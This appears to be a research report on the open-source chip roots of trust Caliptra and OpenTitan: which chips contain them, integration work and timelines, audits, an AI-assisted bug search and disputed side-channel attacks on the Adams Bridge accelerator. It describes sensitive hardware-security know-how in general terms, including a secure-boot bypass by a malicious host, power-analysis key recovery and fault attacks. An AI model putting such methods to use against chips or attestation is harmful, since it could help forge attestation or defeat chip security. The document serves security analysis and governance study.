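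*Caliptra 2.1* (Kelly, 2025) gives the size of the whole subsystem as 1,640,145 logic gates. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists 521,000 of them, almost a third, for Adams Bridge, the accelerator for ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Adams Bridge has since been the target of laboratory attacks. The MCU and the controllers that come with it take up about 278,000 gates, or 17%. The remaining 840,000 or so mostly do the same jobs as the first version did. The subsystem also needs almost 600 kilobytes of memory.

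Caliptra is small for a data-center chip. In 2022 an engineer told SemiAnalysis that the original block would take up well under one square millimeter in a 7-nanometer process. Large processors measure hundreds of square millimeters. Even if the full subsystem is several times bigger than the original, an AI-chip company would have little reason to object to its size. The work of connecting it to the rest of the chip is a more serious drawback.

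Integrators also get the design verification the project has already done. Before each release, according to Kelly, engineers complete a published test plan and clear the errors that automated checks report, including checks on signals that cross between clocks. Outside firms prove properties of the design mathematically, and the founders' verification teams also examine it. The project publishes the tests and their coverage, so integrators can rerun them, but they still have to test the connections between the block and their own chip.

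### From released code to a product

The founders' first expectations were too optimistic. After the October 2022 summit, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft were aiming to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. Version 1.0 came out only in February 2024, so a chip using the final code could hardly have been on sale that year. In April 2024 Shah wrote that companies were integrating version 1.0 into chips that would start to reach the market in 2026. Shah does not attribute this forecast, but it probably came from Google, because it appears next to a quotation from Google engineer Andrés Lagar-Cavilla.

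The new forecast was right, at least for AMD. In October 2024, CHIPS Alliance congratulated its partners on integrating version 1.x, which presumably meant that the block was in their designs. AMD was ramping up production of its sixth-generation EPYC processors in May 2026 and launched them on July 23 (AMD, 2026). By late November, AMD was announcing in its newsroom that the processors were "now available".

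AMD has not said which version of Caliptra it used, but it was probably a 1.x version, because the only quantum-resistant scheme AMD lists for the new processors is LMS. The 1.x versions support LMS, while version 2.0 added ML-DSA. The lag between the release of the RTL and the launch was 29 months if AMD used version 1.0, or 22 months if it used version 1.1, the first with LMS hardware. AMD may also have started integrating the code before it was finished, since AMD was helping to write it.

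By the launch, version 2.0 had been out for 15 months and version 2.1 for nine, so the first big processor with Caliptra was probably two hardware generations behind the newest design. If other chipmakers take as long as AMD did, the first products with version 2.0 will launch between February and September 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on one case, and a company with a shorter design cycle could be faster.

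Most of this lag probably had little to do with Caliptra. AMD releases a new EPYC generation every few years, and a block that isn't ready when the host chip's design freezes can't ship until the next generation. OpenTitan's 33 months from RTL freeze to sale had other causes. Neither project shows that a ready-made block shortens the work after the RTL freeze.

### Which chips contain Caliptra

The public record is thin for a design whose founders wanted it in every data-center chip. This is how things stood in early December 2026:

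| Maker | Product | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | EPYC 9006 server processors | AMD confirms that they contain Caliptra |
| AMD | Instinct MI400 AI accelerators | No public confirmation |
| ASPEED | AST2700 management controller | Trade press report and open-source boot code |
| Axiado | TCU server control chips | Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option |
| Google | Its own chips | Integration under way in 2024, no chip named |
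| Microsoft | Its own chips | No public confirmation |
| Nvidia | Vera Rubin processors and accelerators | No public confirmation |
| Marvell | Bravera SC6 drive controller | Marvell describes a different security processor |
| Samsung, Kioxia, Solidigm | Self-encrypting drives | Helped develop L.O.C.K., no product named |

The evidence is clearest for the EPYC 9006 series. AMD's list of security features by processor generation includes "Integrated Caliptra" for this series and for none of the earlier ones. The same entry includes an enhanced version of AMD's own security processor, which AMD also calls a root of trust. Caliptra therefore seems to work alongside AMD's design, as a passive block would. If so, AMD probably saved little or no development time by adopting it. AMD did gain attestation in a form that its cloud customers had asked for.

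The series includes a model for AI racks, the EPYC 9006 LP, which AMD says is meant to keep the accelerators supplied with data. AMD does not list features separately for each model, so this one presumably has Caliptra too. If it does, an inspector could get a signed report about the processor, but the report would not cover the accelerators unless they had their own root of trust.

ASPEED's AST2700 may have come out before AMD's processors. The trade site ServeTheHome described it as having Caliptra and was surprised to see the chip so early. QEMU, an open-source project that emulates hardware, publishes boot code for the AST2700 that finds the chip's firmware through a Caliptra manifest. Neither source shows when ASPEED began volume production. Servers usually have a management controller like the AST2700, so a popular one could spread Caliptra widely. Axiado also sells control chips for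 servers, but Caliptra is optional in them, so a server with an Axiado chip may not use Caliptra as its root of trust.

Google and Microsoft have said more about their plans for Caliptra than about which products contain it. Shah reported in April 2024 that Google was building Caliptra into its own chips. Google's description of its server security puts Caliptra inside the chip package, but Google doesn't seem to have named a processor or accelerator that has it. Kelly's 2025 slides list Caliptra as part of the security architecture of Microsoft's Azure cloud, but they don't identify any chip that contains it. According to the slides, all new Azure servers have the Azure Integrated HSM, but that is a security chip distinct from Caliptra. Elsewhere, Microsoft presents Caliptra as a contribution to open source. *Announcing Cobalt 200* (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025) says that Microsoft's newest server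 processor will work with the company's latest security technology, which may or may not include Caliptra.

Marvell has helped develop Caliptra, and one of its engineers was due to speak at the October 2026 summit about using Caliptra to distribute keys inside a chip. However, Marvell describes the security processor in its new drive controller as based on an Arm core, whereas Caliptra uses VeeR. Marvell expected to send out the controller's first samples in late 2026, but drive makers may need longer. L.O.C.K., which requires Caliptra 2.1, was still in development toward its own 1.0 release in 2025. If the lag matches AMD's 22 to 29 months, drives that use L.O.C.K. would launch between August 2027 and March 2028.

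No maker seems to have confirmed using Caliptra in an AI accelerator, the kind of chip that matters most for governance proposals. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that the seven new chips of its Vera Rubin platform were in full production, and AMD (2026) advertised its MI400 accelerators as having "advanced security", but neither company appears to have linked these products to Caliptra, which both helped found. Some of them may still contain it. Chipmakers often say little about their security hardware, and MacDonald and colleagues, one of whom works on Caliptra, wrote in November 2026 that open-source roots of trust were now shipping in production. They cited Chromebooks as an example for OpenTitan but mentioned only data-center chips in general for Caliptra.

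## What happened when other chips reused these designs

AMD has not described how it built Caliptra into its server processors. More is known about the work in four other cases of reuse, though none has a full timetable. In three, engineers put OpenTitan designs into something larger, and in the fourth, a company built Caliptra 1.0 into a chip it sells.

### OpenTitan parts in Caliptra

Caliptra's developers adapted the fuse and life-cycle controllers for Caliptra's second generation from OpenTitan's. This work was under way by September 2024, when Gugala (2024) noted in *Making VeeR EL2 Caliptra 2.0-ready* that Caliptra reused several of OpenTitan's peripheral circuits and that the new subsystem was still in development.

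Besides the two controllers, *caliptra ss*, a copy of the subsystem's code repository, has folders for other OpenTitan parts: a power manager, an interface to analog sensors, and TileLink, the bus over which OpenTitan's blocks exchange data. The subsystem uses a different bus, AXI, which is common in large chips, so the repository also has a folder for a bridge between the two buses. Antmicro's *Caliptra Documentation* includes manuals for TileLink and the power manager.

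The developers also had to reconcile two descriptions of a chip's state. The life-cycle controller moves through a series of states, starting with raw silicon, but Caliptra's core takes a three-bit signal that describes its security state. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* has one chapter on translating the controller's states into that signal and another on blocking debugging features in production chips.

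Version 1.0 lacked these controllers, and version 2.0 included them 14 months later. If the developers started after version 1.0, adapting the controllers for that release took at most 14 months. Version 2.0 had many other additions, so the controllers may have taken only a small part of that time. The work continued after the release. CHIPS Alliance published the final integration manual in October 2025, and in March 2026 Google still described OpenTitan's blocks as "being adapted for Caliptra".

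### Darjeeling at Rivos

Rivos, an OpenTitan partner, wanted a root of trust inside its own chips, so it used Darjeeling, the integrated version of OpenTitan. Engineers derived Darjeeling from Earl Grey on a side branch of the code, and lowRISC published an early release in November 2023.

That release was far from ready to build into a chip. The reused security blocks were much further along than the parts that would connect them to a host chip, which Earl Grey doesn't need because it is a separate chip. In its datasheet, OpenTitan offered the design "as-is" and listed what was missing. The circuits for filtering and redirecting bus requests and for letting the host chip control access to test and debugging functions were unfinished. Some bus connections did not exist yet because the scripts for generating them were immature.

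According to OpenTitan, Rivos announced in October 2025, 23 months after the early release, that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. OpenTitan's entry is headed "Darjeeling tapeout", but the tape-out must have come earlier, because provisioning installs secrets in a chip that has already been made. If layout and fabrication took seven or eight months, as they did for Earl Grey, about 15 months remained for finishing the block, connecting it to the host and preparing the provisioning. Rivos may have needed longer for layout because its chip was probably bigger. It could also have started before the release, since it was a partner.

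OpenTitan's timeline has no later entry for Darjeeling, and Rivos does not seem to have announced a product that contains it. The design has been made in silicon, but there is no public evidence that any customer has received it.

### Axiado's wrapper around Caliptra

Axiado put Caliptra 1.0, in its passive mode, into a control chip for servers. Axiado already had a security subsystem, the Secure Vault, with two processors and its own secure boot. It did not change Caliptra's design and built the Secure Vault around it, so that no other part of the chip can reach Caliptra's mailbox directly.

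The Secure Vault also supplies the fuse memory that Caliptra lacks for its secrets and the working memory it lacks for its processor, and it loads Caliptra's firmware at startup. Axiado added a physically unclonable function (PUF) as the source of the device secret. This circuit turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number unique to each chip. Caliptra, in turn, measures the Secure Vault's firmware before that firmware runs.

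Axiado tested the combination with two generations of AMD servers and sells chips and circuit boards that contain it. Axiado gives no dates or durations. This is a favorable case for reuse because Axiado had already built most of the surrounding hardware, and the Secure Vault can take over Caliptra's measuring role if a customer prefers. A company without such a subsystem would have much more to build.

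### Earl Grey inside a university chip

The academic case is the most openly documented. In *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential*, Ciani, Parisi and colleagues (2024) put Earl Grey into a 22-nanometer chip design for robots, drones and similar devices. They considered Darjeeling too unfinished to use. Their version of OpenTitan took up 1.7 of the chip's 7.28 square millimeters, a large share, but the chip is small and much of the area went to memory.

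The team first had to connect OpenTitan, a standalone chip, to a host. It built a bridge from TileLink to AXI, a mailbox for requests from the main processor, and a wrapper to pass signals between parts running on different clocks. OpenTitan can read all of the host's memory, but the host cannot access OpenTitan's internals. The team also added a circuit for moving data and some fast memory, and together these made one hashing function up to 2.7 times faster.

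Replacing the parts that depend on a particular factory had more serious consequences. University groups often can't get fuses, flash memory or analog sensors for the process they use, so the team worked around them:

| Earl Grey has | The university chip has | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses for secrets and life-cycle state | Read-only memory with preset contents | The chip cannot change its state or owner |
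| A locked state at manufacture | A permanent test state | The debugging port stays open |
| A physical source of randomness | A circuit that generates a fixed sequence | The "random" numbers are predictable |
| Built-in flash memory | Ordinary memory, refilled at each start | Boot code and flash controller had to change |
| Analog tamper sensors | None | The chip does not notice physical interference |

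These were sensible choices for a research platform, and Ciani and colleagues say that a product would need the missing functions. But a chip like this could not back up a compliance report. Its secrets are part of the layout, so they would be the same in every copy, and anyone with access to the debugging port could load their own code. The digital logic was free to reuse, but the team left out functions, most of which a root of trust needs to be trustworthy. The paper doesn't give the time the work took.

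### What the integrator still has to do

A commercial integrator can't leave these parts out. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* for version 2.0 has a long table of tasks and the proof required for each. For most, a written statement that the company has complied is enough. A few require a report from the design software or a passing simulation, and five, all about fuses, require a test on the manufactured chip.

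The integrator supplies the fuse memory and burns the secrets into it at the factory. At every start, fixed circuitry or boot ROM code in the host must copy the fuse values into Caliptra before the rest of Caliptra can start. The integrator must also disable any debugging path that could read the fuses in a production chip, and should physically shield the fuses. The integrator is responsible for the key that unscrambles the device secret. Unless the key comes from a physically unclonable function (PUF), engineers wire it into the layout just before tape-out and must keep it confidential.

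*Memories.* All of Caliptra's memory sits outside the block, because each factory process has its own memory designs. For the full subsystem, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Integration Specification* (2025) lists nine memory connections and lets the integrator choose the size of five. Caliptra's core must receive data one clock cycle after requesting it, which limits where layout engineers can place the memory. Repair circuits for faulty memory cells are proprietary, so each company adds its own.

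*Randomness.* Caliptra needs a physical source of noise. CHIPS Alliance expects the source to deliver at least 50,000 samples a second in an older 40-nanometer process and over 400,000 in a newer one. Caliptra tests the samples and discards suspicious ones. One test counts how often a value repeats, and the integrator sets its limit with the formula

limit = 40 / H + 1

where H is the estimated unpredictability of the source in bits. With H = 0.5, the limit is 81 repeats. If the limits are too strict for the real source, the boot ROM may not collect enough good samples and can stall. CHIPS Alliance therefore strongly recommends measuring the noise on the finished silicon and choosing the limits from that. An integrator can share a source with the rest of the chip instead, but this gives weaker protection against attacks that disturb the boot ROM.

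The clock must come from an oscillator on the chip. It has to run for ten cycles before the host signals that power is stable, and the host has to wait another ten cycles before releasing the reset. The integrator must protect the clock from attackers who try to stop, speed up or disturb it. The project tested the design only at 400 MHz and leaves testing at other speeds to the user.

Caliptra uses an identity number attached to each bus request to determine which components may use its mailbox or write its fuse values. This works only if no component can send a request with another component's number, so the integrator has to check every component that can reach Caliptra over the bus. A company upgrading from version 1.x has to redo some of this work because 1.x used a different bus.

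*Test circuitry.* To find manufacturing faults, engineers link a chip's storage cells into long chains and read out their contents, which could also expose keys. The integrator must therefore keep the cells that hold the unscrambling key off the chains. It must also signal Caliptra 5,000 clock cycles before switching the chains on, so that Caliptra can erase its secrets.

During physical layout, the integrator replaces generic placeholders in the RTL with cells from the factory's library. This step can silently remove security features. Caliptra guards against fault attacks partly by doing the same thing twice, but the software that converts RTL into gates tends to delete logic that looks redundant. Engineers must mark the protected cells so that the software keeps them, then check that the resulting gates still match the RTL.

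Someone has to write the host firmware that sends Caliptra a measurement of every piece of firmware and every setting that can change. The integrator decides which firmware and settings these are and lists them in a written declaration. If an AI-chip company left a usage meter's firmware off the list, Caliptra's signed report would not cover it.

*Key provisioning.* CHIPS Alliance advises integrators to have factory rules against leaking device secrets, putting the same secret into several chips, and signing identity certificates for chips that don't exist. The subsystem also uses password-like tokens to unlock some life-cycle states. According to the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide, all of these tokens are stored in fuses except one, which is built into the circuit and so has to be chosen before tape-out.

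After connecting the block, the team has to test it again as part of the new chip. Automated checks on signals that cross between clocks or reset zones produce warnings even for the original design. CHIPS Alliance explains which warnings are harmless, but notes that reports differ between tools, so engineers still have to review the warnings from their own tools.

### Why the code should stay unmodified

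CHIPS Alliance permits very few changes to the code. For the core, it lists seven files that integrators should adapt, two with settings and five with cells that depend on the factory. In the subsystem's main settings file, integrators may change only the size of one boot ROM. Caliptra also has 64 spare input wires for future features, but only one has a function so far. Integrators must tie the others to zero and may not invent uses for them, so a company could not connect a location sensor to one without the project's agreement.

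The main reason is that CHIPS Alliance wants the root of trust to behave the same way in every maker's chips. It also wants to spare integrators common mistakes. An inspector would benefit too, since one review of the code could apply to many chips.

According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a product must pass a trademark audit before its maker can claim to use Caliptra. For unmodified designs and approved chips, OpenTitan lets people use its name without asking permission.

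Modifying a block also weakens the evidence that it works, because the existing test results are for the old code and a small edit can affect functions far from the edit itself. The VeeR processor was already a production-grade core when Caliptra's developers added a less privileged operating mode to it for version 2.0, but they still had to update its memory protection and write new tests for both. They extended a test suite that runs random instructions on the processor and compares the results with a reference model. They also had to improve an open-source simulator, because it could not run the tests they wanted for the new bus.

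OpenTitan's flash controller does not let software write to the flash directly. In the university chip, Ciani and colleagues replaced the flash with ordinary memory, which had to be filled at each start, so they added a path around that protection. The earlier tests of the controller don't show whether an attacker could use the new path. The team did keep its additions compatible with lowRISC's scripts, which makes later fixes easier to adopt.

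### A validated block is not a validated chip

Even for an unmodified block, tests show only that it works under certain conditions. Caliptra's tests assume that its noise source is unpredictable, that the clock is steady, that only Caliptra can read the fuses and that every bus request carries its sender's true identity number. These conditions all depend on the host chip. If one of them doesn't hold, Caliptra can pass all its developers' tests and still be insecure in the product.

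Reuse therefore removes work from the stages before integration but leaves a second round of validation that only the integrator can do. Some of this work comes late in the schedule. Engineers wire in the unscrambling key just before tape-out, when mistakes are hard to fix. They can tune the noise tests and complete the five fuse checks only after the first chips come back. If a customer requires certification, the finished chip must also be certified.

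### How long integration takes

No company that integrated either design seems to have published how many months or engineers the work took. In *From Specification to Silicon*, an August 2026 article on Design & Reuse, eMemory warns that buying Caliptra's fuse memory, PUF and noise source separately drastically increases development cost and time to market, but it gives no figure. eMemory sells the three as a combined product, so it has an interest in making the job sound hard. Buying them separately plausibly does add work, because each part has its own interface and timing requirements, and the integrator must make them work together.

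The public dates give only rough limits:

| Case | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan parts in Caliptra | Caliptra 1.0, February 2024 | Caliptra 2.0, April 2025 | 14 |
| Darjeeling at Rivos | Early release, November 2023 | Provisioning announced, October 2025 | 23 |
| Caliptra in AMD's EPYC 9006 | Version 1.0 or 1.1, February or September 2024 | Launch, July 2026 | 29 or 22 |
| Caliptra in Axiado's chips | Version 1.0, February 2024 | On sale by December 2026 | 34 or fewer |
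| Earl Grey in the university chip | No date | Paper published in 2024 | Unknown |

Rivos's 23 months is probably the best documented figure for putting a ready-made root of trust into a new chip, but it is a poor measure of integration effort because it includes completing an unfinished block, and layout and fabrication that the host chip needed anyway. AMD's interval includes most of the development of a server processor. In both cases, integration could have taken a few months of work spread over a much longer project. The intervals also aren't firm upper limits, because AMD and Rivos had access to the designs before the releases.

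The lower limit is easier to establish, because an integrator can't finish the fuse tests or set the noise limits until it has working silicon, however quickly its engineers connect the block. Layout and fabrication took seven or eight months for Earl Grey, a much simpler chip than an AI accelerator.

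## What audits, automated bug searches and laboratory attacks have found

A company that builds OpenTitan or Caliptra into its own chip saves time only if it can rely on testing that others have done. Both projects test their designs heavily and let anyone inspect them, so the labels "pre-validated" and "openly audited" are partly fair. But reviewers have found dozens of security-relevant bugs in the code, including some in boot ROMs and RTL, which nobody can patch after manufacture. Engineers fixed several of the most serious bugs before any chip contained them, but a search published in November 2026 found new ones.

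### What the projects' own tests measure

Google says OpenTitan has more than 90% code coverage and functional coverage, both for the individual blocks and for Earl Grey's top level, which connects them. Code coverage is the share of the design's code that ran during simulation. For functional coverage, engineers list situations they want to test, such as a reset arriving while a key is loading, and measure the share that occurred.

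High coverage means that the tests reach most of the design, but they can still miss wrong results, because a line of code can run without any test checking what it did. Functional coverage also measures only the situations on a list, so one that nobody thought of doesn't lower the score. The 40,000 nightly tests are most useful for catching changes that break something that used to work.

For Caliptra, the mathematical proofs by outside firms that Kelly describes fill part of this gap, because a proof holds for every possible input, while a simulation tests only some. But a proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down, and it relies on assumptions about the rest of the chip.

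For Caliptra 2.2, lowRISC, Google and Microsoft extended the tests for six parts of the design, according to the CHIPS Alliance preview of the October 2026 OCP summit. These are the VeeR processor, the blocks for AES encryption, keyed hashing and random numbers, and two connections to other chips, SPI and I3C. The new tests feed each block random inputs within legal limits and record which situations occur. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 already contained VeeR and I3C, so companies building chips from those versions have had less test evidence for these two parts. Any RTL fault the new tests find in a part that has not changed since those versions will also be in those chips.

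### The 2023 audit of Caliptra's firmware

Caliptra's first big outside review took place under OCP SAFE, the Open Compute Project's Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement program. Under the program, a device maker hires an OCP-approved security firm to examine the source code and publish a short report tied to the exact firmware version. Buyers can then share that review instead of each commissioning their own.

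Microsoft hired NCC Group to assess Caliptra's security. According to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), two consultants spent 30 person-days on testing between August 16 and September 14, 2023. They reviewed the boot ROM, the small program it loads next, and the main firmware. The RTL was out of scope, but they consulted it when needed and briefly checked the elliptic-curve hardware for common mistakes, finding none.

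Caliptra's developers wrote the firmware in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, but they had switched off some of its checks in hundreds of places. The consultants could not review all of these places in thirty person-days, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach from outside. They found only one memory error, with low impact. They also had to work from an outdated version of a specification that Caliptra follows, because the new draft was open only to members of the industry group that wrote it.

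The consultants reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. One of the high-risk flaws was in the boot ROM's check of new firmware. Caliptra shared a circuit for computing digests with the host processor, and the lock meant to stop both from using it at once was unreliable. A malicious host could have bypassed secure boot by making Caliptra check a clean firmware image and then run a malicious one.

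The other high-risk flaw was in the part of the firmware that creates identities for the host chip's other components. A request from one component could change the key Caliptra used to sign for another, so the signature no longer matched the certificate. This would presumably have made genuine chips fail attestation more often than it let false ones pass.

Kisliakov and colleagues state that the developers had fixed every finding by October 13, 2023, but also list one informational finding in their table as an accepted risk. Version 1.0 came out four months later, so integrators who waited for it received the corrected ROM.

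The consultants also recommended removing the host's access to the digest circuit entirely, which required new hardware. CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification for version 2.0 lists this as a change from the 1.x versions. Chips with 1.x hardware therefore still share the circuit with the host and depend on the corrected code.

The consultants were also concerned about fault attacks, in which someone disturbs the chip to make it skip or misread an instruction. Caliptra's only defense was software that counted function calls and inserted random delays, and it covered only functions in the ROM that programmers had marked by hand. The consultants compared adding more such protections to whack-a-mole and recommended hardware defenses, such as sensors for unusual voltages. CHIPS Alliance leaves physical countermeasures to each company that adopts Caliptra.

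The audit also exposed a weakness in passive mode, the only mode available at the time. Some code in the host chip has to load Caliptra's firmware before Caliptra can measure anything, and Caliptra has no reliable way to measure that code afterwards. Kisliakov and colleagues concluded that the host's loader is the real root of measurement. An inspector who receives a signed report from a chip in passive mode therefore also has to trust the chipmaker's loader, which a review of Caliptra doesn't cover. Subsystem mode reduces this dependence on the host, but AMD's server processors probably use passive mode.

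### An automated search in 2026

The largest published bug search in these designs used AI agents. MacDonald and colleagues built MJOLNIR to look for flaws that depend on how a particular root of trust is supposed to work. Ordinary bug-finding programs look for crashes, but a root of trust can have a serious flaw without crashing, such as accepting a command from an unauthorized caller. A root of trust also contains code that looks redundant but helps it withstand fault attacks.

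MJOLNIR therefore starts with a description, at most 90 lines long, of the project's security rules, and an agent that studies the whole project and answers other agents' questions. Other agents each examine one file and report possible bugs. After duplicates are removed, a reviewer agent rejects findings that the code doesn't support. Another agent tries to write a test that triggers each remaining possible bug in the project's own simulator or test system, without changing the code under test. The reviewer then checks the test.

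MacDonald and colleagues ran the system on six targets with 72,200 lines of code in total:

| Target | Lines of code | Findings left after review | Confirmed by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's main firmware | 12,500 | Varied by model | 37 |
| Firmware for Caliptra's second processor, the MCU | 12,800 | 10 | 9 |
| Caliptra's service for deriving identities | 14,300 | 0 | – |
| OpenTitan's second boot stage | 1,300 | 3 | 3 |
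| Earl Grey's top-level RTL | 23,500 | 5 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT, firmware for security chips on server boards | 7,800 | 11 | 10 |

Maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs, but some are duplicates. The 37 findings in Caliptra's main firmware come from nine scans with three AI models, and a bug is counted once for each scan that found it. Three of those scans produced 24 confirmed findings but only about 16 distinct bugs. The total number of distinct bugs is therefore between about 43, if the other six scans' 13 findings were all repeats, and about 56, if none were.

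The count also depends on the definition of a bug. MacDonald and colleagues include missing countermeasures, even if an attacker would need some further ability to exploit the gap. Three Caliptra maintainers judged 138 findings from MJOLNIR and simpler systems without knowing which system had produced them. On the 56 findings that more than one person judged, they agreed 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. One reviewer rejected 32 of the 56 and another rejected 15, mainly because the first cared more about whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself. The researchers settled the 26 disputes by rechecking the code, and counted 20 as real. Six of the 24 confirmed findings from the first model depended on these rulings.

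Lundin, a member of the MJOLNIR team, works on Caliptra. Two other members, Miguel Osorio and Timothy Trippel, had earlier worked on OpenTitan's security at Google, and the CHIPS Alliance preview lists Osorio as a speaker on Caliptra 2.2's new tests. This experience helped the team describe the projects' security rules accurately. The team had an interest in making its tool look good, but the projects' maintainers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of bugs in their own code.

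### How much the search missed

To measure what MJOLNIR overlooks, the researchers also collected 34 security-relevant bugs that were present in the March 2026 release of Caliptra's 2.1 firmware and that its developers fixed between April and October 2026. Five of the bugs had public security advisories, and one of those five let an attacker bypass the authentication of firmware updates for the MCU. MJOLNIR found 10 of the 34 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. A single agent without the surrounding system found at most 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon.

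Even the better scan missed half of the known bugs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents flagged 18, but the reviewer wrongly dismissed eight of them. Results also varied between scans, and 16 of 25 distinct findings appeared in only one of five scans of Caliptra's main firmware with that model. A scan that reports nothing is therefore weak evidence that code is sound. For example, the scan of Caliptra's identity service reported no findings, but NCC Group's consultants had found 11 of their 26 problems in that part of the firmware in 2023.

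At least ten of the 34 known bugs were in boot ROM code, judging by the researchers' descriptions and file names. A chip made with the March 2026 ROM would keep them permanently. No company is publicly known to have shipped such a chip.

The five RTL findings for Earl Grey are the strongest evidence that security bugs can remain despite high coverage. A single scan with the cheaper model, costing about $146, found all five. MJOLNIR reproduced them in simulation, and the maintainers confirmed them. The affected code includes the wiring between blocks, the flash controller and the circuit that handles alerts. MacDonald and colleagues withhold the details because nobody can fix RTL in chips already in use. They don't state whether the bugs are in the chips sold in Chromebooks or only in newer code.

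At this price, an AI-chip company could repeat the search many times before tape-out for a tiny fraction of the cost of one set of masks. Three root-of-trust projects already use MJOLNIR to check proposed changes, and they scanned more than 800 in four months. Attackers can run it too, because its code is public.

### Testing OpenTitan against faults before manufacture

Functional tests check a circuit under normal conditions, so they can't show whether its defenses work when someone disturbs the circuit. Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or lowRISC, examined this for OpenTitan in *SYNFI* (2022), about a year before the first tape-out.

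SYNFI works on the netlist, the list of gates that software generates from the RTL. It makes two copies of a small part of the circuit and changes one or more gates in one copy to imitate a fault. A logic solver then searches for inputs that make the copies' outputs differ without setting off an alert. Because SYNFI examines the gates, it also shows whether the software that generated them deleted protective duplicate logic.

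Nasahl and colleagues studied OpenTitan's AES block, which encrypts data, before it had protection against faults. They found that a single fault in any of several places could break its security. One of these places was the counter that tracks how many rounds of encryption the block has completed. Ten of the 18 single faults they tried on the counter changed its value, and the encryption is weaker if the counter skips ahead.

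The team then added redundant counters, some counting up and others down, and an alarm that goes off if their values are inconsistent. The part of the circuit they examined grew from the equivalent of 20 simple gates to 156. When they tested it again in one representative state, no single fault could change the count unnoticed, but about 45 of the 34,652 combinations of up to two faults still could. The team contributed this and other protections to OpenTitan's public code.

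They also tested parts that already had protection. For example, they proved that faults of the kind and number they assumed could not move the life-cycle controller from the production state to a debugging state. These proofs cover only selected circuits in selected states, and they leave out some attacks, such as learning a secret from faults that have no visible effect.

Nasahl and colleagues warn that designers under schedule pressure may skip manual fault simulation because it is slow and error-prone. Doing this work early helped with AES, where the repair required changes to the code but no new photomasks.

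### The dispute over Adams Bridge

Outside researchers have concentrated on Adams Bridge, the part of Caliptra that handles the newer quantum-resistant cryptography. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it processes, so someone who records the power use while the chip makes many signatures may be able to work out the secret key. Anyone who has a Caliptra chip's signing key could forge its attestation reports. This matters most when the suspected cheater owns the chip, because an owner can measure it for as long as necessary.

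The first release of Adams Bridge, in October 2024, supported only ML-DSA signatures. In January 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported the first power-analysis attack on it in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*. They targeted modular reduction, which brings intermediate results back into a fixed range of numbers, and recovered the key from about 10,000 recordings on an FPGA.

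This result is limited to a version that the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen described as "unprotected" when he announced his talk for May 2025. He then reviewed the RTL of the same release and reported that the signing hardware did not split the secret key into random shares. This splitting, called masking, is the standard defense against power analysis because a single share reveals nothing about the key.

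Adams Bridge masks some steps and protects others by shuffling (doing them in an unpredictable order). Full masking would need more chip area. Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, examined this compromise in the later version that also supports ML-KEM. For ML-DSA, the calculation they studied has eight layers of small operations. Adams Bridge masks the first and relies on shuffling for the other seven.

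The designers argue that this is enough. Each small operation combines two 23-bit numbers, so an attacker has to consider

2²³ × 2²³ = 2⁴⁶ possibilities.

The hardware also chooses one of 64 orders for each layer. If this uncertainty multiplies across the seven unmasked layers, the total is

2⁴⁶ × 64⁷ = 2⁸⁸,

which is out of reach.

Iskander and Kirah dispute the multiplication. They argue that an attacker can deal with one layer at a time, so the work adds up across layers. Shuffling 64 operations raises the number of recordings an attacker needs by a factor of at most about 64². Even on assumptions that favor the designers, this gives

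2⁴⁶ × 7 × 64² ≈ 2⁶¹.

On assumptions that favor the attacker, Iskander and Kirah estimate 2²⁷ or less. A laptop can do 2²⁷ simple calculations in about a second, while 2⁶¹ would take a large computing cluster. Both figures also include physical measurements, which are much slower. The range is wide because there are few measurements from real chips. Iskander and Kirah did not recover a key, and as of September 2026 they knew of no published attack that had recovered one with the protections switched on.

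The two sides also have conflicting test results. A standard leakage test compares power recordings for fixed and random inputs, and a score above 4.5 suggests the chip is leaking information. The designers found no significant leakage in a million recordings with masking and shuffling enabled. Iskander and Kirah simulated the RTL and got a score of 13.2 for the part that includes the masked layer and an unmasked one, so the test doesn't show that the masking failed.

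There is another reason to treat their numbers with caution. The first two versions of their paper reported that the same test had passed, but the third opens with several pages of corrections that reverse this result and withdraw other claims. The basic facts about the design are more certain, because anyone can check in the public RTL that Adams Bridge masks only one layer and draws six random bits to shuffle each layer.

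In *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026), Iskander and Kirah used a proof checker to establish a limit on leakage when every stage is masked and fresh random numbers separate the stages. Someone observing one wire would then see any particular value with a probability of at most 2/q, where q is 8,380,417 for ML-DSA. Adams Bridge doesn't meet these conditions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, but Iskander and Kirah stress that this doesn't mean Adams Bridge is insecure.

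In *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, presented in 2025, the designers Bisheh-Niasar and Emre Karabulut of Microsoft list built-in countermeasures and the highest security level among the accelerator's features. (Merve Karabulut, who reported the attack, is a different person.) Iskander and Kirah quote a later paper in which the designers call exploiting the remaining leakage "entirely impractical". The designers also plan to mask modular reduction, the step that the 2025 attack targeted. Leaving it unmasked saves 24% of the area, according to their figures. Iskander and Kirah note that this extra masking would be hard to justify if shuffling were clearly sufficient.

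The designers also limit their claim to attackers who can't practice on an identical device. This assumption is weak for AI chips because an owner with thousands of them can practice on some of them. Iskander and Kirah add that anyone can reproduce the public design on an FPGA with equipment costing less than $10,000.

### Poor validation or useful openness

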